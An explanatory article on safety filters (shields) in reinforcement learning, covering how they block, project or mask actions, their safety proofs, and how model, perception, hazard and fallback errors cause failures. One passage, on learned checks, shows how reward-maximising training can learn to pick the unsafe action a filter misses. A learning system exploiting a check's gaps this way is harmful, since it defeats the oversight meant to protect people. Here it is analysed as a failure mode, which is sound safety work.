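# Can a safety filter that blocks actions cause new failures in reinforcement learning?

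## How a filter blocks actions in a reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a car, perhaps its position and speed), takes an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. The agent chooses an action in each state according to its policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network. Learning means adjusting the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

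Trial and error is poorly suited to machines that can hurt people, because the agent has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. One response is a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces or forbids those it classifies as unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers can also shape the reward so that dangerous actions score poorly, or give the agent a second cost signal to keep low. Neither measure stops an unsafe action at the moment the agent picks it.

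Computer scientists who work on formal verification call such a filter a shield. Aerospace engineers call it run time assurance and also use it to protect human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up.

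### The decision problem

The standard mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probabilities of each next state s′ given s and a. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the agent maximises the expected value of the return

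r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1.

Many algorithms estimate a value function Q(s, a), which *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. After every step, a Q-learning agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The update credits one action with the outcome, and without a filter it is clear which action that is.

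### One time step through a filter

In one example, a car drives at 10 m/s towards a wall 11 m away. Ten times a second, it chooses to accelerate at 3 m/s², coast, or brake at 5 m/s².

The policy proposes to accelerate. The filter predicts that the car would then be moving too fast to stop before the wall, so it replaces the proposed action with full braking. The environment receives only this executed action. A tenth of a second later, the car is 10.025 m from the wall and moving at 9.5 m/s. The agent then stores the state, action, reward and next state as a learning record, which it uses to update the policy. The reward and next state come from braking, but the designer chooses whether the record lists the action as "accelerate" or "brake", and that choice affects what the agent learns.

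This was one intervention. Had the policy proposed to brake, the check would have passed and the filter would have changed nothing.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the control-engineering literature, finds the same three parts in every filter it surveys: a monitor that checks the action, an intervention scheme that alters it, and a fallback policy that can keep the system safe if it takes over. The fallback may never run, since the filter often only makes sure that it remains available.

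### Replacement, projection and masking

Filters differ in what they do with an action that fails the check. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) reviewed 47 works that offer hard safety guarantees and sorted them into three families. The function φ(s, a) equals 1 if action a passes the check in state s, and 0 otherwise.

**Replacement** swaps a failed action for one that a fixed rule ψ supplies:

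a_exec = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise.

The filter can replace a blocked action with one from a failsafe controller, such as full braking, or with a random draw from the allowed actions. A failsafe controller is the only practical option when there is no time to work out the whole set of allowed actions.

**Projection** looks for the allowed action closest to the proposed one:

a_exec = the action â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1.

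If the car has a continuous pedal and is travelling at 10 m/s with 11 m left, the strongest acceleration that still leaves room to stop is exactly zero. Projection therefore replaces "accelerate" with "coast", whereas the failsafe rule would have applied hard braking. Projection needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, which a list of discrete options may not have.

**Masking** removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses, and rescales the probabilities of those that remain:

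π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s), with the sum over the allowed actions a′.

Suppose the policy gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.6, "coast" 0.3 and "brake" 0.1. If the filter masks "accelerate", the probability of "coast" rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and that of "brake" to 0.25. When Q-learning uses a mask, its update also takes the maximum over only the allowed actions. Masking requires the filter to identify a reasonably large set of allowed actions in every state. If it can verify just one or two, the agent has too few actions to compare and cannot learn properly.

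Different ways of replacing a blocked action give the agent different experience, even when they block the same actions. Projection concentrates trials on the boundary of the allowed set, as Krasowski and colleagues note. A failsafe rule makes the agent try the failsafe action repeatedly, and random replacement spreads trials evenly across the allowed set.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a preemptive shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, and a post-posed shield, which checks the chosen action and corrects it if necessary. Masking is preemptive, while replacement and projection are post-posed. A post-posed shield can be added to a finished policy that wasn't designed for one. The agent can also rank several actions and let the shield take the highest-ranked safe one, which keeps the substitute closer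 to what the policy preferred. A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, but with discrete actions it removes the ambiguity about which action to record for learning, because the action the agent picks is always the one that runs.

### Why checking the next state is not enough

The obvious check is to predict the next state and block the action if that state is a crash. The car shows why this fails. At speed v and braking rate b the car takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers

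v²/(2b)

metres. At 10 m/s and 5 m/s² that is 10 m. A car 9 m from the wall has hit nothing, and its next state will not be a collision either, but no action can save it: with full braking it still strikes the wall at √(10² − 2·5·9) = √10, or about 3.2 m/s.

The coasting car covers 1 m per step, so a filter that looked only one step ahead would approve coasting until less than 1 m remained, then brake too late and collide at about 9.5 m/s. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls it the fundamental problem of safety-critical control that actions which break no constraint now can make a later catastrophe unavoidable.

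The same reasoning applies to systems that don't move around. Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield that keeps a 100-litre water tank from overflowing. The tank's inflow valve can let in 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another 6 litres could arrive before the valve can close.

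### The maintainable safe set

What the filter has to protect is therefore the ability to stay out of trouble. For the car, the states that have this ability are those with

d ≥ v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the wall and a standstill exactly at the wall counts as safe. In general, let F be the set of failure states. A set Ω of states outside F is controlled-invariant if every state in it offers at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Ω again. The largest such set is the maintainable safe set: the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system safe from then on. An action is allowed in a state s of Ω if every next state it could produce is also in Ω.

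This is why the filter in the example allows coasting but blocks accelerating. Coasting for one step from 11 m leaves the car 10 m away at 10 m/s, just inside the set. Accelerating leaves it 9.985 m away at 10.3 m/s, and the car needs 10.6 m to stop from that speed.

When the number of states is finite, a program can find the maintainable safe set by working backwards from the failure states. It marks these as dangerous, then marks each state where the environment could respond to every available action with a move into a dangerous state. It repeats the second step until there are no more states to mark. The states left unmarked form the maintainable safe set. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a delivery drone on a grid where wind can push the drone diagonally. A cell one move away from a building is marked as dangerous if wind could cause a collision on both of the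 useful moves out of it. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the graph of states and moves, but this graph may be enormous.

Continuous systems are harder. The exact numerical method becomes impractical beyond about six state variables, according to Hsu and colleagues, so many filters use a smaller set that they can check at run time. One common way is to simulate the proposed action followed by the fallback, which avoids computing Ω explicitly. For the car, coasting for one step and then braking takes 1 + 10 = 11 m, which just fits, while accelerating and then braking takes about 11.6 m and fails. How much this check allows depends on the fallback. A car that could also swerve would be safe in many states that a brake-only simulation rejects.

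A control barrier function is another way to carry out the check, and is popular for projection. It is a function h that is zero or positive on the safe set, and the filter limits how fast h may fall by requiring dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive constant α. With h = d − v²/(2b), the room to spare, the designer can choose α to set how early the filter intervenes. At α = 10 per second, the filter starts to slow a car coasting at 10 m/s when it is 11 m from the wall. At α = 1 per second, it starts at 20 m and the braking builds up gradually. Both settings prevent the crash, but the smaller α leaves the agent much less freedom.

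### The proof of safety and its assumptions

A filter's safety guarantee is proved by induction. The system starts in Ω. If it is in Ω at step t, then at least one allowed action exists, by the definition of Ω. The filter executes an allowed action, either the policy's own or a substitute, and every state that can follow an allowed action is in Ω. The system is therefore in Ω at step t + 1 and, by induction, at every later step. Since Ω contains no failure state, the system never fails.

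Nothing in this argument depends on the policy. An untrained network that proposes actions at random is as safe as an expert one, which is why the guarantee can hold during training as well as afterwards. The argument does depend on the following conditions:

- The first state lies in Ω. From outside the largest such set, no fixed policy can guarantee safety, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove.
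- The filter's model includes every next state that the real environment can produce. The model may be cruder than reality so long as it errs on the side of too many possibilities.
- The filter knows the current state, at least to within an error that the check takes into account.
- The filter finds an allowed action in time, and the machine carries out that action.
- Nothing goes wrong between two time steps. Hsu and colleagues warn that a check at discrete moments does not by itself cover the interval.
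- F contains every outcome that the designers want to prevent. The induction goes through without this condition, but it then proves safety from the wrong list of harms.

The proof does not involve reward. A car that parks and never moves again stays in Ω forever, so the induction does not guarantee that a filtered agent will finish its task or learn anything useful.

### Failures that a filter introduces and failures that it misses

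A filter introduces a failure if the failure would not have happened in the same task without the filter, and misses one that would have happened anyway. An agent fails here if it crashes, stops making progress, or learns a worse policy.

Suppose the road is icy and the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s², but the filter's model uses 5 m/s². The car needs 20 m to stop, but the filter lets it coast at 11 m from the wall, and the car hits the wall. If the policy would also have driven into the wall without the filter, the filter missed the failure. Suppose instead that the policy was about to take a turning before the wall, but the filter's model contains no turnings. The filter brakes hard and a lorry hits the car from behind. The filter introduced this failure, because the unfiltered car would have turned off unharmed.

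Whether a filter introduced a failure or only missed it can depend on what the comparison holds fixed. For example, an agent trained with a filter might always approach walls at full speed because the filter has always braked for it, and then crash on ice. Switching the filter off at that moment would not have prevented the crash, so with the policy held fixed, the filter only missed the failure. But an agent trained without the filter might have learned to slow down early, and by that comparison the filter introduced the crash. Claims about harm from a single intervention require a comparison with the policy held fixed, while claims about learning require comparing two complete training runs.

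Most objections to filters concern failures that the filter itself introduces. The substitute action may do damage. The agent may also get stuck, as when robots froze among pedestrians and prototype self-driving cars settled for the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway, examples that Hsu and colleagues describe. A policy that keeps driving the system toward the edge of the safe set can make the controls switch rapidly between its own action and the override. A filter with an incomplete model may steer the agent into a hazard that the model omits. Overriding actions can also slow exploration and make it harder to tell which action led to a reward, as Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge in an article that otherwise recommends the method. The agent may come to depend on the filter, since training does not discourage unsafe proposals if the filter always replaces them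 with safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep their post-posed shield switched on after training. Oh and colleagues prove that a filter that blocks only what it has to need not lower the agent's final return, provided that the filter is perfect and the learning algorithm converges.

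## Hazards the filter gets wrong or leaves out

The safety proof applies to the real machine only as far as the filter's model covers what the machine can do. Krasowski and colleagues take the strict view that methods with hard guarantees do not apply when no model covers all the safety-relevant dynamics. Designers then have to use methods that make unsafe actions less likely but do not rule them out.

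The filter's model can be wrong about how the machine moves, where it is, or what could damage it. If the filter's check is a trained neural network, it can make mistakes even when that model is right.

### Wrong dynamics

Take the icy road again, this time with brakes that deliver only 2 m/s². The car is travelling at 10 m/s, 12 m from the wall, and the filter, which still assumes 5 m/s², lets it coast. The car really needs 25 m. Even if it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall at

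√(10² − 2·2·12) = √52 ≈ 7.2 m/s.

The filter will do worse because it keeps approving actions until 10 m remain, and full braking from that distance ends in a collision at about 7.7 m/s.

One remedy is to model a range of conditions and compute the safe set for the worst of them. If braking may be anywhere between 2 and 5 m/s², the filter has to require d ≥ v²/(2·2). At 12 m from the wall, this limits the car to 6.9 m/s even on a dry road, where the dry-road model would allow 11 m/s. The 2 m/s² lower bound is still an assumption, and the filter fails again on a surface that allows only 1 m/s².

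Another remedy is to check the model while the machine is running, which helps when a mismatch shows up early enough to avoid the danger. A tenth of a second of full braking should slow the car to 9.5 m/s, but on the ice it only slows to 9.8 m/s. That difference is easy to detect once the car brakes, but if it first brakes 10 m from the wall, it can't stop in time.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested filters under this kind of mismatch. In these filters, a neural network called a world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how that list will change after an action. A second network, trained on those predictions, estimates how safe the result is. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Three existing filters let the car hit an obstacle. Two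 of them had an alarm for model error, and neither alarm went off. One alarm checks whether several networks make different predictions, but these networks had all learned the same dynamics, so their predictions were similar. The other compares the safety estimate with its own training target, but both came from the same wrong model.

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the next observation. From the recent errors it works out a radius q that should contain most of them, and it then uses the worst safety value V of any state z within that radius of the predicted state ẑ:

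V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

When the car entered the slippery patch, the errors jumped, the radius grew, and the filter steered away in time. The method has drawbacks. On a real robot arm it took about 40 milliseconds a step, roughly twice as long as the methods it was compared with. In a simulated task where an arm had to shelve a globe without toppling a vase, more episodes ended unfinished after the researchers distorted the model, because the policy had never learned to resume after an intervention. The accompanying theorem limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often crashes happen. With the settings used for the arm, it allows errors to exceed the radius on 30% of steps, or more in short runs. It also assumes that deployment resembles the calibration data. The filter's recovery actions can break that assumption if the calibration runs contained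 none.

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) go further and let the shield re-estimate the dynamics as it runs. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of pre-trained functions, Σ bᵢgᵢ(s, a), and refits the weights bᵢ to the latest observed transitions, so the weights change when friction or gravity changes. It then adds a margin for the remaining prediction error. On simulated benchmarks with parameters the agent had not met in training, this gave a better trade-off between return and safety than the methods they compared it with. Their theorem relates the average violation rate to the prediction error, which is a much weaker result than the induction proof.

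### Wrong state

A filter with a perfect dynamics model can still fail if it starts from the wrong state. If a car is approaching a wall at 10 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.2 seconds old overstates the gap by 2 m. The filter applies full braking when the reading drops to 10 m, but the car is then 8 m away and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

If designers can bound the errors, they can build them into the check. With a distance error of at most e_d and a speed error of at most e_v, the condition becomes

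d̂ − e_d ≥ (v̂ + e_v)²/(2b),

where d̂ and v̂ are the measured values. Errors of up to 1 m and 1 m/s raise the distance required at 10 m/s from 10 m to 13.1 m.

In one well-documented case, which involved no machine learning, automatic controls acted on a false reading. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began to send false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found that the flight control computers responded to false spikes in the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) by pitching the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured.

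The computers had protection against bad data. They compared the three units, and if one of the two they normally relied on deviated, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. Spikes 1.2 seconds apart got past this protection. Peer reviews, safety assessments and simulations in the early 1990s had not found the gap. It is known to have caused only this one pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours. The computers introduced the failure, in the sense defined earlier, because the aircraft was in normal cruise until they acted.

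Agents that perceive the world through a neural network face perception errors much more often. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, measured the effect on trained agents in four small simulated tasks. Given the true state, their shields would allow only actions that keep the system safe, so the failures come from misperception. Because the shield cannot see the state, it maintains a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each action and observation. The perception network's error rates come from limited data, so the strictest version of the shield allows for a range of error rates and tracks a whole set of beliefs. It permits action a only if

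Σ b(s) φ(s, a) ≥ β for every belief b in the set,

where φ(s, a) is 1 if the action is allowed in state s, and β is a threshold between 0.5 and 0.95. If the aircraft could equally well be left or right of the runway centreline, and each case calls for the opposite correction, neither correction reaches a high threshold and the shield blocks both.

The results below are for the threshold that gave each shield its fewest failures. "Stuck" means that the shield blocked every action.

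| What the shield uses | Aircraft taxiing: failed | Aircraft taxiing: stuck | Obstacle grid: failed | Obstacle grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | about 1–2% | about 98–99% |
| One belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Tracking a set of beliefs cuts failures compared with tracking a single belief, but more runs get stuck, and a quarter of the taxiing runs still fail. The formal guarantee is weak over long runs. In these tasks, it ensures that the chance of staying safe for H steps is at least β^H, which is only 36% for β = 0.95 and 20 steps. Tracking a set of beliefs was also too slow for the two larger tasks, which have 82 and 344 states. In one of these, balancing a pole on a cart, a single observation almost identifies the state, and every shield that could run kept 97–99% of runs safe without getting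 stuck.

Delayed information causes similar problems on real hardware. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded motions of a robot arm using a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and gave the filters images that were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old. The best existing filter prevented half as many failed throws as the filter that tracks prediction errors.

### Missing hazards

A filter with accurate dynamics and perfect sensors can still steer the agent into a hazard that its designers never listed. In an invented example, a policy driving towards a traffic cone gives "straight on" a probability of 0.5, "left" 0.2 and "right" 0.3. The filter's list of hazards includes the cone but not the ditch on the right. Masking "straight on" raises the probability of "right" to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This lowers the total chance of an accident from 80% to 60%, but doubles the chance of driving into the ditch,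 which is the worse accident.

Aviation engineers have measured this effect in simulation. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. To evaluate it, engineers compare each simulated encounter with the same encounter without TCAS. Chludzinski (1999) used this comparison to separate the near-collisions that TCAS failed to resolve from those it induced. Tang, Piera and Guasch describe induced collisions as a widely known problem in congested airspace.

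In *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis*, Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith (2009) simulated encounters with two intruders, where a manoeuvre that avoids the first may lead into the second. TCAS left 72% of the near-collision risk of an aircraft without TCAS when it responded to only one intruder, and 13% when it took both into account. Leaving out one hazard therefore removed most of the benefit, though TCAS still prevented more near-collisions than it caused. Even when it took both intruders into account, TCAS induced about five times as many near-collisions as in one-on-one encounters, which Billingsley and colleagues expected because there are two aircraft to hit. TCAS advises a pilot and does not learn, so these figures apply to learning agents only by analogy.

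A filter can also cause failures by making its designers willing to accept a more dangerous policy. Suppose that without a filter, a company would only release a driving policy that makes a dangerous move at most once every 100,000 km. With a filter that stops 99% of such moves, the company releases a policy that attempts one every 100 km. One dangerous move then gets past the filter every 10,000 km, which is ten times the rate the company would have accepted without it. International aviation rules guard against this by requiring air traffic services to plan the separation between aircraft without relying on onboard collision-avoidance equipment.

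Filters sometimes leave out a hazard by design. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the safety specification to "legal" or "passive" safety. Because this doesn't count an unavoidable collision against the agent if someone else causes it, a system can be provably safe and still have collisions.

When an unlisted hazard is discovered, designers can add it to the filter. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, automate this with a table. Whenever an action has a catastrophic result, the shield stores that state-action pair and blocks it from then on for every agent that shares the table. The researchers tested this on a grid where some tiles occasionally turn to lava. In the single-agent test, the shielded agent never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated one within 200 episodes. It was also the only one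 to converge reliably on the best policy. Most of the others hardly moved by the end, because the penalty for lava was 1,000 points and the reward for reaching the goal was only 10. When ten agents shared a table, they found the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables.

The method can block a hazard only after it has caused damage once. It also assumes a finite list of states, a table small enough to store, and an agent that is told which action was the mistake. Shperberg and colleagues call these assumptions strong, and the last may be the hardest to meet. If a car brakes but still hits a wall, braking was the right action, and the mistake was approaching too fast several seconds earlier. A trained classifier could replace the table and recognise new mistakes that resemble old ones, but it might block safe actions or let the agent repeat a mistake that the table would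 have prevented.

### Learned checks

Many recent filters use a neural network to check actions, because exact methods cannot handle systems with many state variables. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) design a reward for which the exact value function is positive throughout the maintainable safe set and negative outside it. A filter that replaces any action with a value of zero or less is then provably safe. But training only approximates that function, so the guarantee no longer holds. They compensate by raising the threshold until the failures stop. In a simulated driving task, they searched over settings and chose a threshold of 67.38, and the filtered policy then completed all its test episodes safely. A higher threshold shrinks the set of states that the filter treats as safe, so it also blocks more harmless actions.

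*FAITH* (2026) likewise describes its learned safety value as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate. One reason is approximation error. The other is that the training method discounts future danger, so even perfect training can converge to a slightly different function from the one that defines safety.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on two driving tasks. One relied on a learned value function and let some violations through, though fewer than either of two standard training methods without a filter. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and it allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. This second filter had an advantage because the simulated car is safe once it stops, which is not true of an aircraft.

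Designers usually estimate a learned check's error rate on a sample of actions. That estimate can be far too low once a policy has trained with the filter in place, because training favours errors that increase reward. Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, of which 900 are safe and give a reward of 1, and 100 are unsafe and give a reward of 10. The filter blocks 99 of the unsafe actions and substitutes a safe action that gives a reward of 1. In a test with random actions, an unsafe one gets through about once in 1,000 tries, but a policy trained to maximise reward can learn to choose it every time.

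Suppose the agent now learns by multiplying the probability of every action by e^(0.1 × reward) after each round, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Each round, the probability of the hundredth unsafe action grows by a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5, relative to each of the others. It starts at odds of 1 to 999, but the agent chooses it more than half the time after eight rounds and 89% of the time after ten. The filter is still as accurate as before on random actions, but a designer who relied on the figure of 0.1% would by then have underestimated the risk almost 900-fold.

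By the earlier definition, the filter missed these failures rather than introducing them, because an agent trained without it would also have settled on unsafe actions. The effect requires an unsafe action that earns more reward than the safe ones and enough exploration to find it, but the agent doesn't have to represent the filter or try to avoid it.

### An early experiment with a learned blocker

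Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a learned filter on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a human watched an agent learn and replaced any action that was about to cause a "catastrophe", and the agent received a penalty for proposing it. A catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong; shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders; and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and it filtered the agent's actions for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. They set its threshold low to avoid missing catastrophes, even if that meant blocking some safe actions.

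Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

With an earlier version of the Blocker, deaths in Road Runner were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Some deaths in this game lead to a higher score, and through trial and error the agent had reached situations unlike those in the Blocker's training data, where the Blocker made mistakes. A test early in training would have missed this. In Pong, however, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe by several agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. This is probably because a paddle near the bottom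 of the screen always looks much the same, whereas there are many ways to die in Road Runner.

Saunders and colleagues repaired the Road Runner Blocker by spending 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000 training frames and training it again, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Later methods build such updates into training:

- *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains its safety network on data closer to the current policy's own behaviour, because in practice this seems to give better estimates of the probability of failure.
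- *FAITH* keeps a large store of old data, so that examples of unsafe and borderline actions remain available after the policy has stopped producing them.
- *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works in rounds. In each one it retrains the dynamics model on the data collected so far, trains the filter inside that model until it passes an evaluation, and only then trains the policy behind the filter.

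Updating works only if someone or something can label the new mistakes, and labelling by humans takes a lot of time. Saunders and colleagues estimate this time by multiplying the time per label, the number of frames watched per attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Attempted catastrophes become rarer as the agent improves, so a human has to watch for longer to collect the same number. An agent that already avoided the forbidden zone would try to enter it only about once in 100,000 frames, and labelling enough examples would take 110 days.

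## When the substitute action causes the harm

Even when a filter is right to block an action, the substitute action can itself cause an accident. In the earlier examples, braking keeps the car from hitting the wall, but braking on a level crossing could leave the car in front of a train.

### Common fallbacks

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A place where standing still is safe | On a level crossing, in fast traffic, or in the air |
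| Continue the last verified plan | A stored plan that ends safely, and surroundings that still match the predictions behind it | Someone steps into the road after the filter checked the plan |
| Switch to a backup controller | A controller that works from every state in which it might take over | The backup responds to the wrong kind of emergency |
| Take a random allowed action | Time to work out the set of allowed actions | The check passes some dangerous actions, or successive draws cancel out |
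| Ask a human | Time for an answer, and a safe way to wait for it | The danger develops within seconds, or many machines ask at once |

Random replacement is the method most vulnerable to errors in the safety check. Suppose 5% of the actions that pass the check are dangerous. Each random draw then has a 5% chance of picking one, and over 20 interventions the chance of at least one dangerous substitute is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Engineers can test a fixed failsafe action in advance, but they can't test every action a random draw might produce.

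Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement performed better on average than projection or masking in two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. In those tasks the filter used a safe set computed beforehand, so every substitute was safe. The result doesn't carry over to a machine whose fallback has to work in traffic.

### Simulating the backup before approving an action

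A switching filter, which engineers call a simplex filter, hands control to a backup controller whenever a proposed action fails the check. Many such filters make the check by simulating the backup. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare several versions in a common notation. The simulation runs the policy π for a switching time T_S, then the backup π_b for a backup horizon T_B. Let x(τ) be the simulated state after τ seconds, C the set of states that break no safety constraint, and E a set of end states in which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. Then

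Valid(s; T_S, T_B) = 1 if x(τ) ∈ C for every τ from 0 to T_S + T_B, and x(T_S + T_B) ∈ E; otherwise 0.

The simplest filter sets T_S to a single time step Δt:

a_exec = π(s) if Valid(s; Δt, T_B) = 1, and π_b(s) otherwise.

At each time step, the filter does the following:

1. It estimates the current state and reads the proposed action.
2. It simulates that action for one step, followed by the backup for T_B seconds.
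3. It looks for a violation anywhere along the simulated path, including in the middle of a step. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) handles this by counting an action as a failure if the motion touches the failure set at any point.
4. It checks that the path ends in E.
5. If both tests pass, it executes the proposed action and stores the simulated backup plan. If either fails, it runs the backup.

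Before approving an action, the filter simulates the backup from the state that action would lead to. If it rejects the next proposal, it therefore already has a verified plan, provided the machine started with one and the simulation was accurate. The guarantee also depends on the horizon, the end states and the backup itself.

The car needs two seconds to brake from 10 m/s. Suppose the filter's horizon covers only one second of braking, and the filter does not require the simulated car to be stationary at the end. It then approves a 0.1-second step of coasting if the car has room for that step and one second of braking, which together take 1 + 7.5 = 8.5 m. At 9 m from the wall, it lets the car coast. One step later the car is 8 m away, and even under full braking it hits the wall at √(10² − 2·5·8) = √20, or about 4.5 m/s. If the filter does require the simulated car to be stationary at the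 end, it brakes even on an empty road, because the car cannot stop from 10 m/s in one second.

A filter doesn't need E if it simulates to the end of the task. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) defines safety up to a fixed end time, which suits training episodes of limited length. A robotaxi has no such end time because it must always avoid collisions.

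Kim and colleagues simulate a robot in a corridor with a moving obstacle that fills its width. The obstacle travels at 3 m/s and the robot at no more than 1.5 m/s, so the robot can't outrun it or safely stop in the corridor. The end states (E) are a pocket in the side wall and the goal area, and the backup drives the robot to the pocket. If the designers had counted any standstill as safe, the filter could have approved a plan that left the robot in the corridor, where the obstacle would hit it after the simulation ended. The formula can't reveal this mistake because it takes the designers' choice of E as given.

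A poor backup makes the filter intervene where the policy was safe. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, a car drives at 10 m/s in a clear motorway lane. The backup moves the car to a designated lane, across a lane that another vehicle occupies. The single-step filter made this lane change although carrying straight on was safe, and it left the policy in control only 67.5% of the time. The car completed the drive, but the filter could have caused a collision if the model had misjudged the other vehicle's speed.

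A method called gatekeeper reduces such interventions by trying many values of T_S and keeping the longest that passes. With a search of up to six seconds, it left the policy in control for the whole motorway drive. But this also lets gatekeeper approve an action when switching to the backup immediately would fail, as long as switching later would work. If another vehicle does something unpredicted in the meantime, the car may have no verified way to stay safe.

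### When no action passes or the check runs late

Inside the maintainable safe set, there is always an allowed action. A machine can leave that set if an obstacle appears suddenly or the model is wrong. Even inside the set, a crude check may fail to verify any action. In either case, the formula above selects the backup, even if the backup can no longer succeed.

Projection has no such default. If no action meets the constraints, its search returns an error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's requirements, along with feasible corrective actions and fresh state estimates. Without a fallback, the software might respond to the error by repeating the last command, "coast". The car that is 9 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time would then hit it at 10 m/s, with ten times the energy of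 the collision under full braking.

One remedy is to let the filter break the constraint by an amount δ and make this expensive. It then chooses the action a that minimises

‖a − a_proposed‖² + Mδ²,

where M is a large number. For the car, this selects full braking. With several constraints, the designer also has to decide which to break first, because a single value of M could treat mounting the kerb as no better than hitting a pedestrian.

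A correct answer can also arrive too late, which delays braking just as an out-of-date distance reading does. It is safer to make the stored backup plan the default, so that the car starts braking unless a new approval arrives before the deadline. The car will then sometimes brake only because its computer is slow.

In Kim and colleagues' corridor test, the single-step check took 1.3 milliseconds on average. Gatekeeper took 10.9 milliseconds, or 1.3 when it tried the switching times in parallel. These averages are all well under the 100 milliseconds between decisions, but the slowest check also has to finish within that time.

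### Handing control back to the policy

After an intervention, the machine is often in a state the policy would not have reached by itself, such as stopped in a traffic lane or at an odd angle to the road. If training never included such states, the network is extrapolating. In the experiments described earlier, the robot arm that failed to resume shelving a globe had this problem.

Some policies use a record of their recent actions. If the record lists the actions the policy proposed rather than those the filter executed, it misrepresents how the machine reached its current state. Designers can record the executed actions instead. They can also start some training episodes from the states in which the fallback tends to leave the machine.

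Designers can also require more distance for handing control back to the policy than for taking it away. Suppose the fallback starts braking at 10 m/s, 11 m from the wall, and the policy may resume only when the remaining distance is at least 1.2 times the stopping distance. The policy then regains control at about 7 m/s, 6 m from the wall. The gap between the two thresholds helps prevent the rapid switching described earlier.

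### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Two incidents in San Francisco show how automated fallbacks can fail in deployed robotaxis. They are evidence about the design of fallbacks, not about how filters affect learning, because neither was a reinforcement learning experiment.

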